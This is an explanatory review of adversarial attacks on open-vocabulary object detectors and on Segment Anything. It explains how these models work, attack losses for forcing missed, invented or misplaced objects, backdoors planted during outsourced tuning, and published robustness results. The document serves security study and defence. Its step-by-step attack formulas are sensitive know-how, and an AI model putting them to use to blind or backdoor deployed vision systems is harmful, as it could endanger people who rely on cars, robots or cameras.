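# Adversarial attacks on open-vocabulary detectors and promptable segmentation models

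## How do these models find what a prompt asks for, and where can an attacker interfere?

Open-vocabulary detectors and promptable segmentation models are vision models that let the user specify what to look for at the time of use. An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around the objects named in a text prompt, including categories absent from its training labels. A promptable segmentation model outlines the pixels of the object indicated by a prompt, which is usually a point or a box, though the newest models also accept a short phrase. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, the photographed scene, the prompt or the model itself that makes the model report objects incorrectly.

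Older detectors have a fixed set of labels, such as the 80 everyday categories of COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. To add a category, someone has to label new pictures and retrain the detector. With an open-vocabulary detector, the user types the name of the object instead. This convenience explains the interest in using these models outside photo software. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) mentions autonomous driving, robotics and surveillance, and *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) covers the detector YOLO-World.

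### From a prompt to a set of boxes

A model might be given a photograph of a cat and a dog on a pavement, with no truck, and the prompt "cat. dog. truck." A neural network called an image encoder turns the photograph into a few hundred or a few thousand vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers that summarises one small region and, after several layers of processing, some of its surroundings. A text encoder turns the words into vectors of the same length. Training has adjusted the two encoders so that the vector for a region showing a cat and the vector for the word "cat" point in similar directions.

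The detector then compares every region with every word. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write this comparison as S = O·Pᵀ in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, which introduced the detector GLIP. O has one row per region and P has one row per word. Each entry of S is the dot product of a region's row and a word's row, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts each score s in S to a probability between 0 and 1. When a name has more than one word-piece, as "traffic light" does, GLIP averages the pieces' probabilities.

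Suppose the region over the cat scores 1.4 for "cat", −2 for "dog" and −4 for "truck". These scores convert to probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.02. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.35, the region keeps only the label "cat". Meanwhile, a second small network computes the region's four box coordinates, and the detector outputs the box with its label. It labels and boxes the dog in the same way. No region scores high enough for "truck", so the detector outputs no truck.

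An attacker can make the cat's box disappear by lowering the region's raw score from 1.4 to −1, which reduces the probability to 0.27, below the threshold. The region does not need to resemble something else, such as a dog or a truck.

Detectors differ in when they combine text and image information. OWL-ViT does so only at the end. Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (*Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, 2022) took an image encoder and a text encoder already trained on billions of captioned web images, and attached two small components to the image encoder, one for labels and one for boxes. The smallest version divides a 768-by-768-pixel image into 576 squares and predicts one candidate object per square. The model scores each candidate against a query using the inner product described above, then shifts and scales the result by learned amounts (*Video OWL-ViT*,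 2023). The text encoder processes each query separately, so adding "truck" to the list doesn't change the score for "cat". The image vectors don't depend on the queries, so each extra query takes little computation. Minderer and colleagues ran all 1,203 category names of the LVIS benchmark against every test image.

Li and colleagues call that arrangement late fusion and argue for combining image and text features earlier. GLIP takes the whole prompt as one string, with the category names separated by full stops. In each of the last few encoding layers, every region vector receives a weighted sum of the word vectors, every word vector receives a weighted sum of the region vectors, and the next layer works on the results. The features of the cat's region therefore depend on the whole prompt, including the parts unrelated to cats.

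Grounding DINO combines image and text features at three points (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The first module blends the two much as GLIP does. The second ranks the image vectors, typically more than 10,000 of them, by their best match with any word in the prompt and keeps the top 900 as starting points for boxes. The third refines those 900 using both image and text features again, and the final scores are dot products with the individual word-pieces. The model also blocks unrelated category names from influencing one another inside the text encoder, so "truck" can't alter the vector for "cat" there, but it could still do so later, when the text and image features are blended. An attacker can also target the selection step, since a region that drops out of the top 900 no longer starts a box of its own.

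YOLO-World is built for speed, and its text encoder can be absent when the detector runs. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-World*, encode the user's list beforehand with the text half of CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions. They then fold the resulting vectors into the detector's own weights. Those vectors have two uses, as *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) notes: they steer the middle of the network, where it gathers image features at several scales, and they serve as the yardstick for the final match. For a region vector e and a word vector w the score is

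s = α · (e/‖e‖) · (w/‖w‖) + β

where α and β are learned constants. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the angle between the two vectors, so an attacker has to turn the region's vector and gains nothing by shrinking it. Cheng and colleagues measured 52 images a second on one 2017-era graphics card, which is quick enough for live video.

In OWL-ViT, the region vectors do not depend on the prompt. If an attacker damages the vector for a region containing a cat, the model compares that same damaged vector with "cat", "kitten" and "pet", and may fail to match any of them. In GLIP and Grounding DINO, the vectors change with the prompt, so damage computed for one wording may not work for another, but a bad word in the prompt can also affect the image features. These expectations are inferred from the architectures, and experiments are needed to determine how much the differences matter.

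### From a click to an outline

The best-known promptable segmentation model is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). Mintun, Ravi and colleagues built it from three parts in *Segment Anything* (2023). *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) describes how SAM handles prompts as the basis of many later variants.

Suppose the user clicks on the dog. A large image encoder has already converted the photograph into a grid of vectors and stored it. The prompt encoder converts the click into a vector that combines its coordinates with a learned marker identifying it as a point. The mask decoder, which is much lighter than the image encoder, passes information in both directions between the click and the grid, enlarges the grid and computes one number per pixel. Once the grid is stored, the prompt encoder and mask decoder take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, and a second click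 on the cat reuses the same grid.

*Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first study of adversarial images against SAM, explains how the model turns numbers into an outline. A pixel belongs to the mask if its number is above zero and to the background otherwise. Background pixels typically sit around −10. To erase the dog, an attacker must push every one of its pixels below zero, but can shift them together because they all draw on the same stored grid.

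A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM outputs three candidate masks, each with an estimate of how well it fits. If an altered image lowers a good mask's ranking without changing the mask itself, software that keeps only the top-ranked candidate can return the wrong one without the user noticing. SAM can also work without a user. Mintun and colleagues generated most of their training masks by prompting it with a regular 32-by-32 grid of points on each image and filtering the results.

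SAM outlines objects but does not name them, so developers combined it with a detector. Grounded SAM, which Zhang and colleagues mention among the early extensions, joins Grounding DINO to SAM so that a user can type a word and get an outline. SAM relies on the detector's boxes in this setup, so if the detector misses a dog, SAM has no box to work from. Two successors to SAM do more within a single model. SAM 2 follows objects through video using a memory of earlier frames. SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase and outlines every instance of it, a task that Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, call promptable concept segmentation. The model multiplies each candidate's score by an estimate of whether the named thing is in the image at all.

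### Three ways to be wrong

In the photograph of the cat and the dog, a miss is an object the model fails to report, such as the cat if it gets no box. A hallucination is a reported object that is not in the photograph, such as a "truck" on bare pavement. A mislocation is an object reported with the right name but in the wrong place or with the wrong outline, such as a "dog" box around the lamp post next to the dog, or a SAM mask that covers the dog and half the pavement.

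These three words cover most of what attackers try to do. Raj and Arora, for example, distinguish an "object disappearance attack", which is a miss, from an "object misclassification attack", in which the detector gives a real object the wrong label. Misclassification combines two errors, since a detector that labels a dog as a cat has missed a dog and hallucinated a cat. In a robot or a car, either error may cause harm.

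### What the attacker changes

The oldest kind of attack adds a perturbation, a small change spread over the whole image and computed to make the model fail. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one value. With the common budget of 8/255, each value can rise or fall by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Most people will not see the difference.

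Such small changes can be enough because an image has so many colour values, about 1.77 million at 768 by 768 pixels. Suppose that, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the cat's score changes at a rate of only 0.0001 per unit change in each value, rising for some and falling for others. If the attacker moves every value by the full 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about 5.6 (1.77 million × 0.0001 × 8/255), more than the 2.4 needed in the cat example above.

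Real networks are not that obliging, since the helpful direction for each value changes as the image changes. The standard answer is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes small steps and recomputes the directions after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε )

x₀ is the original image, xₜ is the image after t steps, and L is a quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the negative of the cat's score. The gradient ∇L shows how to change each colour value to raise L, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus. The step size is α (unrelated to the constant in YOLO-World's score), and "clip" brings any value outside the budget back within it.

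Two steps on two colour values illustrate the mechanism. The values start at 100 and 200, the budget is 8 and the step size is 6. The gradient is initially positive for the first value and negative for the second, so the first step gives 106 and 194. The attacker then recomputes the gradient on the changed image. If it is now positive for both values, the second step gives 112 and 200. The first value is now 12 away from its original, which exceeds the budget, so the clip returns it to 108. The second is back at its original value, so the clip leaves it unchanged.

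Zhang and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A pixel value pushed in the same direction at each step reaches its limit after four steps, so the other six matter only for values whose direction changes. They also test the older fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole budget in one step.

A perturbation computed this way is tailored to one image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes failures when added to many different images. It is more practical against a video feed, where an attacker doesn't have time to run ten steps per frame, but it is harder to find because the same pattern has to work on all the images.

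An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers one area of the image, like a sticker. Within that area, the attacker can use any colours. The patch's advantage is that an attacker can print it and hold it in front of the camera, without having to alter the image file.

A backdoor attack can look like an adversarial patch attack, but it works quite differently. A patch exploits weaknesses the model already has, whereas a backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training or adaptation and that a chosen trigger later activates. Raj and Arora give the example of a small sticker on an ambulance that makes a tampered detector label it an ordinary vehicle. The same sticker would do little to an untampered model. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because the tampered model behaves normally on images without the trigger.

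### What the attacker knows

PGD uses the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attack that uses the weights is white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have them. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a model they do have and hopes that it also works on the target.

White-box access is a more realistic assumption for these models than for ordinary commercial software. The trained weights of SAM, Grounding DINO and SAM 3 are public, so an attacker can download the same file as the victim. The assumption is weaker when the victim has retrained the model on private data or runs an unknown model behind a web service.

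Attackers on promptable models may also not know the prompt, an input that older detectors don't have. An attacker may have all of SAM's weights without knowing where the user will click, or all of Grounding DINO's weights without knowing whether the operator will type "truck" or "lorry". An attack that still works under a prompt the attacker did not foresee is a cross-prompt attack. Zhang and colleagues classify this as black-box because the attacker lacks some needed information. It is clearer to keep the two separate, because an experiment can be white-box for the weights while the prompt remains unknown. The attacker may also know or not know the defence. An adaptive attack is recomputed with the defence in place, and testing a defence only against older, ready-made attacks is a weak test.

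### How researchers count the damage

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region matches the true one. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, they share 5,000 and cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. Under the usual minimum of 0.5, the first box counts as correct and the second as a mislocation.

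For masks, researchers usually report mIoU, the average IoU over many objects. The score depends on which reference mask they use. Zhang and colleagues compare SAM's mask on the attacked image with its own mask on the clean image, so the score without an attack is always 1.0. Studies that use hand-drawn outlines start from a lower score, because SAM's masks don't match those outlines perfectly even on clean images. Scores from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

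Detectors are scored by average precision (AP), which combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real objects found. As boxes are added from most to least confident, recall never decreases and precision tends to fall. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. The COCO version averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and mAP is the mean over categories.

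AP has two weaknesses that matter for attacks. In *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine an image with one red car and one blue car, and a detector that cannot tell colours apart and puts both labels on both cars. For "red car", one box is right and one is wrong, so precision is 0.5 at full recall. The same is true for "blue car", so the detector gets an mAP of 0.50 even though it cannot distinguish the two descriptions. The second weakness is that AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size. An attack that lowered every score by the same amount would leave AP unchanged, as long as the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes, but a deployed detector with a score threshold could return no boxes at all.

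Carion and colleagues object to AP on similar grounds, and for SAM 3 they count only predictions with a confidence above 0.5. Their score is

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

The first factor, pmF1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model finds and outlines instances in images that contain the named thing. The second is a correlation between −1 and 1 that measures how well the model judges whether the thing is present. In one comparison, SAM 3 scores 0.659 and 0.82, which multiplied together and by 100 give a cgF1 of 54.0. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for either one lowers the score. An attack that made SAM 3 report every concept as present in every image could leave pmF1 at 1, but the correlation, and therefore cgF1, would be zero.

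The attack success rate is the share of targeted objects on which the attack has its intended effect. It is the most direct measure but the least standardised, because the denominator can vary. Suppose a test set has 200 cats, and the detector finds 180 of them in clean images and still finds 45 of those after the attack. If we count only the cats that the attack removed, the rate is 135 out of 180, or 75 per cent. If we count every cat missing from the output, it is 155 out of 200, or 77.5 per cent, but that includes 20 cats that the detector missed without any attack. The difference between the two rates is larger for weaker detectors.

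### Where an attacker can act

The attacks fall into four groups according to what the attacker tampers with. One target is the prompt, which in some systems is written by software rather than the user. Carion and colleagues let a multimodal language model turn a complicated request into short phrases for SAM 3, examine the masks and try again. Anyone who can influence that language model can influence the prompt. Adaptation is the least visible of the four targets. Raj and Arora describe a user who gives a detector and a few hundred labelled pictures to an outside firm for tuning, and gets back a model that works well but contains a backdoor.

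| Place | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | Colour values in the digital picture | Access to the file or video feed; for PGD, also the weights of the target or a similar model | A perturbation within 8/255 that pushes the cat below the threshold |
| The scene | Whatever the camera photographs | Physical presence, and a pattern worked out in advance | A printed patch on the side of a van |
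| The prompt | The words, click or box | Influence over the person or program that supplies it | A rewording under which the detector misses the truck |
| The adaptation | Parameters added or retrained for a new task | A part in tuning or distributing the model | A backdoor that a small sticker sets off |

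## Can an altered image make an open-vocabulary detector miss, invent or misplace objects?

Altered images can make open-vocabulary detectors less accurate, as published tests on OWL-ViT, GLIP, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World show. These tests are few, and nearly all of them use images computed to fool a different model. They also measure the damage by average precision, which falls whether the detector misses a cat, labels it a dog or draws its box in the wrong place, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage consists of misses. No published experiment appears to have used small colour changes to make any of these four detectors report an absent object or move a box to a spot the attacker chose. The evidence for invented and misplaced objects comes from other kinds of model.

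### What the attacker minimises

PGD optimises a single number, and each kind of failure requires a different one. For convenience, we define each number as a loss that the attacker minimises, which only reverses the sign in the PGD formula.

For a miss, the attacker lowers the match between the image regions and the word. A threshold of 0.35 corresponds to a raw score of −0.62. In the earlier example, the region over the cat scored 1.4. Suppose two neighbouring regions also cover much of the cat and score 0.9 and 0.2. If the attacker pushes only the best region below −0.62, the detector may still box the cat from the next one, whose probability is 0.71. The loss therefore has to include all of them:

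L_miss = Σᵢ max(sᵢ + 0.62, 0)

Here sᵢ is the raw score of region i for "cat", and the sum covers every region that could yield a box on the cat. The loss starts at 2.02 + 1.52 + 0.82 = 4.36 and reaches zero only when all three regions are below the threshold. The "max" keeps the attacker from wasting effort on a region that is already below it. To remove every detection from the image, the attacker sums this loss over every word in the prompt.

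For a hallucination, the attacker picks a region and raises its score for something absent. If s is the region's score for "truck", the loss is

L_hall = max(−0.62 − s, 0)

If a region of bare pavement scores −4 for "truck", an attacker has to raise that score by 3.38 to reach the threshold, which is more than the 2.02 drop that pushes the cat's best region below it. But the attacker needs only one region to cross the threshold, and can start with the closest of the 576 in the smallest OWL-ViT. The prompt is a bigger obstacle. An open-vocabulary detector computes a score for "truck" only if the operator has asked for trucks, whereas a detector with a fixed label set that includes trucks always computes one. An attacker therefore cannot make an open-vocabulary detector report a truck when it has been asked only for cats and dogs.

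For a mislocation, the attacker works on the box. If the detector puts the dog's box at centre (x, y) with width w and height h, and the attacker wants x*, y*, w* and h* instead, a suitable loss is

L_loc = |x − x*| + |y − y*| + |w − w*| + |h − h*| − λs

In the last term, s is the region's score for "dog" and λ is a weight the attacker chooses. This term keeps the score up while the box moves. Without it, the misplaced box's score could fall below the threshold, and the detector would miss the dog instead of misplacing it. The rest is close to what detectors minimise during training, except that the attacker substitutes a false box for the true one. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, list squared and absolute differences among the standard training losses for boxes.

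The architecture also allows an attacker to misplace an object without changing the box coordinates. If the attacker lowers the "dog" score for the region over the dog and raises it for the region over the lamp post, the output is again a "dog" box around the lamp post.

### GLIP and Grounding DINO beside fixed-label detectors

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to a side-by-side comparison. They used EBAD, a 2023 attack that computes one perturbation against several detectors at once, in the hope that it will also work on others. They attacked the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set, limiting each perturbation to 10/255 and each image to at most ten iterations, with RetinaNet, an older detector, as the nominal target. They then tested the altered images on more than twenty detectors, including five versions of GLIP and two of Grounding DINO.

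The table shows the percentage of its mAP that each detector lost at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attack used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 for the column headed "two", and added SSD and FCOS for the column headed "four". All four are fixed-label detectors. Swin-T, Swin-B and Swin-L are small, medium and large image encoders.

| Detector | Takes text | Random noise | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | No | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
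| DETR (ResNet-50) | No | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | No | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| RTMDet-L | No | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| GLIP (Swin-T) | Yes | 3.3 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | Yes | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-T) | Yes | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | Yes | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The detectors that take text resist the attacks well. Random noise of the same size would have caused about a third of the smaller Grounding DINO's loss in the last column. Nguyen and colleagues put the losses of RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO below 10 per cent, which holds for the images from two detectors but not for those from four, where the weakest version of GLIP loses 13.6 per cent. They suspect that newer architectures and larger training sets explain the resistance.

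This robustness can't be credited to the language training, because RTMDet, a recent detector with fixed labels, loses about as much as GLIP with the small encoder, and so does a small YOLOv3. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with access to its weights, it lost 43 per cent of its mAP, the most of the seven detectors they compared. Under attacks computed on the other six, it lost 4 per cent on average, the least of the seven. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not correlated. A detector can do well against attacks computed on other models because it differs from those models, and GLIP and Grounding DINO differ greatly from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

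The perturbations also did more damage on small objects than on large ones, which an average score doesn't show. With perturbations from four detectors, the bigger Grounding DINO lost 3.5 per cent of its score on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 14.2 per cent on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Both figures use the stricter score that averages over ten IoU thresholds.

The comparison tested only COCO's 80 categories, and all the detectors had trained on COCO images, so it used GLIP and Grounding DINO as ordinary detectors and did not test their open vocabulary. The results therefore don't show whether attacks work better or worse against categories that a model learned only from captions.

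### With the detector's own weights

GLIP is the only one of the four that Nguyen and colleagues attacked white-box. On 500 images, EBAD used GLIP's own weights to cut its mAP by 14.9 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for Faster R-CNN, 18.3 for FCOS, 22.8 for the larger YOLOv3 and 27.4 for RetinaNet. Only DETR lost less, at 8.0 per cent. At face value, these results make GLIP one of the more robust detectors in the comparison.

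The EBAD result is weak evidence of how much GLIP can withstand. EBAD was designed for black-box use and is a poor white-box attack. In the same paper, an older method called TOG, which works directly on the detector's outputs, cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by 55.6 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for EBAD with the same perturbation budget and number of iterations. Nguyen and colleagues did not try TOG on GLIP. They also found that EBAD did slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN after one iteration than after ten, and they report that the average perturbation shrank over those iterations from the full budget of 10 to around 5.

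DETR, which had seemed the most robust model under EBAD, is a better test because a stronger attack on it exists. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, a 2025 conference paper, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues cut the mAP of DETR with the same ResNet-50 encoder from 42.1 to 4.1 in ten iterations, a loss of 90 per cent. The two studies use different image sets and AP scores, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable, but these differences are very unlikely to explain the gap between this loss and the 8 per cent loss under EBAD.

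Their method, AFOG, changes how PGD spends its budget. Ordinary PGD moves every colour value by the same step. AFOG multiplies the perturbation P, pixel by pixel, by an "attention map" A that it computes at the same time:

x_adv = Π(x + A ⊙ P)

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and Π brings the result back within the budget. At the start, A is 1 everywhere and P is random. Each iteration computes the gradient for both. The attack updates P using only the sign of its gradient, as PGD does, but updates A using the normalised gradient itself, so pixels with more influence on the loss get a larger multiplier. The attention map A usually concentrates on the objects first and then spreads. In one picture of a boat, it highlighted the sky above, which a person would be unlikely to choose. Yahn and colleagues report that the attention map improved the attack by up to 30.6 per cent compared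 with the same attack without it.

The general version of AFOG lowers the detector's confidence in the correct boxes and labels. To cause misses, AFOG sets the target output to an empty list and pushes the detector towards it. To cause hallucinations, it drops the usual confidence threshold and pushes the detector to report all the weak candidates that appear as real objects with a score of 1. On AlignDETR, a DETR descendant, the general attack reduced mAP from 51.4 to 18.1, the version for misses reduced it to 1.6, and the version for hallucinations reduced it to 1.4.

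None of the targets that Yahn and colleagues name takes text. They range from DETR, with 40 million parameters, to EVA, with over a billion, and are tested on COCO's 80 fixed categories. One of them, DINO, is the fixed-label detector that Liu and colleagues later combined with text to make Grounding DINO, so its result is the best available clue to how Grounding DINO would fare. DINO with a Swin-L encoder fell from 56.8 to 7.3 under AFOG. Grounding DINO adds words to that design, but an attacker can compute gradients through its dot products with word vectors as easily as through a list of fixed labels, so it would be surprising if Grounding DINO withstood a white-box attack of this kind. Results on other fixed-label detectors also suggest this. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that DETR models are vulnerable even to basic attacks such as the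 one-step fast gradient sign method. Phuc, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, claim white-box success rates of up to 100 per cent on a group of detectors that includes YOLOv8 and a Swin model.

Results from related models only suggest how open-vocabulary detectors would respond to altered images, and direct measurements seem to be missing. White-box perturbation results from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find for Grounding DINO or YOLO-World, and seemingly also for OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT. The recent attack by Raj and Arora targets Grounding DINO, but it works through a backdoor. Researchers have studied these detectors much less than SAM, which Zhang and colleagues attacked with white-box access in the year it was released.

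### OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO on new backgrounds

The tests in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) come closer to the way people use these models. They ran OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO zero-shot (without further training for the test) on three collections of difficult pictures. The only adversarial images are those in COCO-DC with adversarial backgrounds.

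The pictures come from *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024), which selected 1,127 COCO photographs with a clear division between objects and surroundings. A segmentation model cuts out the object, and a captioning model describes the scene. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then keeps the object and paints a new background to match the caption. For the adversarial version, Malik and colleagues adjusted the generator's internal representations of the image and caption over 30 iterations so that an image classifier would mislabel the finished picture.

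This attack is very different from a perturbation within 8/255. The attacker may change the background without limit, so a person would see the difference at once, but may not touch the object. No detector, including these three, was used to compute the pictures, and Malik and colleagues expected only limited transfer from a classifier to detection. In a companion test on ImageNet, an image classification dataset, the accuracy of the classifier they optimised against fell from 98.5 to 2.0 per cent. On the COCO pictures, the AP of Mask R-CNN, a standard fixed-label detector, fell from 58.0 to 37.1.

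Chhipa and colleagues report these scores, as mAP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds:

| Background | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 42.5 | 49.8 | 40.4 |
| Painted from the caption | 34.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| Coloured | 33.4 | 29.3 | 44.4 |
| Textured | 30.6 | 28.4 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial | 22.8 | 24.6 | 34.7 |

OWL-ViT loses 46 per cent of its score on the adversarial backgrounds and YOLO-World loses 51 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Mask R-CNN. Part of this loss occurs without an attack. A background that the generator painted from the plain caption, with no optimisation, lowers OWL-ViT's score by 8.3 points, and the adversarial version lowers it by another 11.4. For YOLO-World, the textured backgrounds cause 85 per cent as much loss as the adversarial ones, so an attacker would gain fairly little from the optimisation in this test.

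Grounding DINO loses only 14 per cent, and Chhipa and colleagues call it the most robust of the three detectors. They may well be right, but its baseline is odd. On the original photographs, it scores lower than it does on three of the four altered sets, and lower than OWL-ViT, which it easily beats on COCO as a whole. If its score on the caption backgrounds is the fairer baseline, the loss is nearer 19 per cent, which is still by far the smallest of the three.

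The test was also easier than real use because Chhipa and colleagues prompted the detector only with the names of the categories in each picture. For a picture of a cat and a dog, it never had to look for trucks. The drop in score can therefore reflect missed objects, poor boxes or confusion between the cat and the dog, but not invented objects from categories absent from the picture.

The other two collections used by Chhipa and colleagues involve no attacker. COCO-O contains 6,782 pictures in six styles or conditions, such as sketches, tattoos and bad weather. Grounding DINO averages 41.5 on them, YOLO-World 23.4 and OWL-ViT 16.0. COCO-C adds 15 kinds of ordinary corruption to COCO photographs at five strengths. Between the mildest and the strongest impulse noise (random specks), YOLO-World drops from 25.8 to 0.9, OWL-ViT from 19.6 to 5.1 and Grounding DINO from 22.7 to 13.4. For Grounding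 DINO, comparisons between strengths are safer than comparisons with the clean score of 48.4, which Chhipa and colleagues took from the model's own paper. That score probably comes from a different set-up. In their tests, the model scored 26.1 after the slightest change of brightness and 24.9 after the strongest, and the slightest change is unlikely to have nearly halved the score if the strongest lowered it so little further.

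Ordinary corruption such as snow and blur is a real problem for outdoor cameras, but doing well on it is poor evidence that a model can resist an attack. Malik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on adversarial perturbations held up better against adversarial backgrounds, but their accuracy declined significantly on new backgrounds that no one had optimised. There is no obvious reason to expect robustness to snow and blur to carry over to PGD any more reliably.

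### Invented objects

Of the three failures, hallucination has the least evidence for open-vocabulary detectors. For fixed-label detectors it is well established, both by AFOG's results and by the version of TOG that fabricates objects, which removed 27.5 per cent of YOLOv3's mAP in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. TOG's version for misses removed 39.2 per cent, but average precision (AP) is a poor measure of hallucinations, so the difference doesn't show that they are harder to cause. Suppose a set of pictures contains ten trucks, the detector finds all ten with a confidence of 0.9, and an attack adds a hundred false trucks at 0.6. AP stays at a perfect 1.0 because the false boxes all rank below the real ones, even though an operator with the threshold at 0.35 sees 110 trucks.

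A direct test of whether an attack makes a detector invent objects would prompt it for absent objects and compare how often it reports them before and after the attack. Such errors matter beyond cars and cameras because researchers have begun using these detectors to check other models' output. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that hide objects from vision-language models, uses GLIP to check captions. When a model's caption for an attacked picture mentions a new object, GLIP searches that same picture for it. If no box reaches a confidence of 0.3, the object counts as a hallucination. This is a sensible way to avoid counting differences of wording, such as "automobile" for "car", as hallucinations, but it assumes that the perturbation doesn't affect GLIP. If it did, GLIP could miss a real object or confirm an imaginary one, making the measured hallucination rate too high or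 too low.

### Misplaced boxes

The most detailed experiments on moving boxes used a different kind of model, MiniGPT-v2, a language model with 7 billion parameters that also accepts images. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked it in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Given a picture and a phrase such as "the dog on the left", MiniGPT-v2 writes the coordinates of a box as text, piece by piece, without a list of candidate regions or a score threshold. The attacker has the weights and a budget of 16/255, twice the common one, and runs PGD for 100 iterations. Without an attack, the model gets about 81 per cent of its boxes right at the usual minimum IoU of 0.5, averaged over three standard collections of phrases.

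Gao and colleagues tried two ways of making the model put the box in the wrong place, no matter where. The first lowers the probability that the model outputs the correct coordinates, which requires knowing the phrase. It reduced accuracy to 33.9 per cent. The second uses neither the phrase nor the box, and pushes the image encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. It reduced accuracy to 23.2 per cent. Gao and colleagues think the second method did better because it damages the visual features on which everything later depends.

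They also tried to move the box to a chosen place. The "exclusive" attack is meant to make every phrase produce the same box in the top left corner, covering 4 per cent of the picture. The model put its box there for 61.8 per cent of phrases on attacked images, against 0.13 per cent on clean ones. The "permuted" attack swaps boxes among the objects in a picture, so that "cat" yields the dog's box and "dog" the cat's. The model produced the swapped box for 30.1 per cent of phrases on attacked images, against 8.9 per cent on clean ones. The authors attribute the exclusive attack's higher success rate to the corner box being larger and always in the same place. The swap may still be more worrying, since both boxes land on real animals and look plausible.

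The attack on the image encoder would need the least adjustment to work on an open-vocabulary detector. An attacker could push OWL-ViT's region vectors, which don't depend on the prompt, away from their original values in the same way. The outcome would probably look different, however. MiniGPT-v2 answers each of these phrases with a box, so damage to its vision shows up as a box in the wrong place. A detector can return nothing, and often would if its damaged region vectors matched no word well. The same perturbation may therefore cause a misplaced box in MiniGPT-v2 and a miss in a detector. Targeted attacks may be easier against a detector, because it already has hundreds of candidate boxes spread over the picture, and the attacker may only have to change which of them scores highest for "dog".

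## Can Segment Anything be fooled when the attacker knows where the user will click?

An attacker who knows where the user will click can easily fool SAM. In May 2023, soon after Meta released the model, Zhang and colleagues removed about 99 per cent of the mask area by changing each colour value by at most 8/255. They had the model's weights and knew where the click would fall. This is the easiest case for an attacker and was the first to be studied. They tested the original SAM, not its successors.

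### Why lowering the outputs erases the mask

SAM's masks have no labels to change, so Zhang and colleagues made removing the mask their basic goal, which means pushing SAM's output below zero for every pixel in the mask. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), a later study of attacks on SAM 2, reports that SAM 2 uses the same threshold.

Suppose a row of five pixels crosses the dog, and a click on the dog gives the outputs −9, 6, 8, 5 and −14. The middle three pixels form the mask, and the outer two are already background. To erase the mask, the attacker has to lower the three positive outputs by more than 6, 8 and 5, respectively.

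The simplest loss is the sum of the five outputs, but the attack could lower it by 26 by pushing the last pixel from −14 to −40, without changing the mask. Another simple loss is the sum of the squared distances between each output and −10, a typical background value. This no longer rewards extreme values, but it also pulls the last pixel up from −14 to −10, which doesn't help the attacker. In a photograph that is mostly background, many pixels may also start below −10.

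The loss that Zhang and colleagues use, ClipMSE, treats any output below −10 as if it were −10:

L = Σᵢ (max(yᵢ, −10) + 10)²

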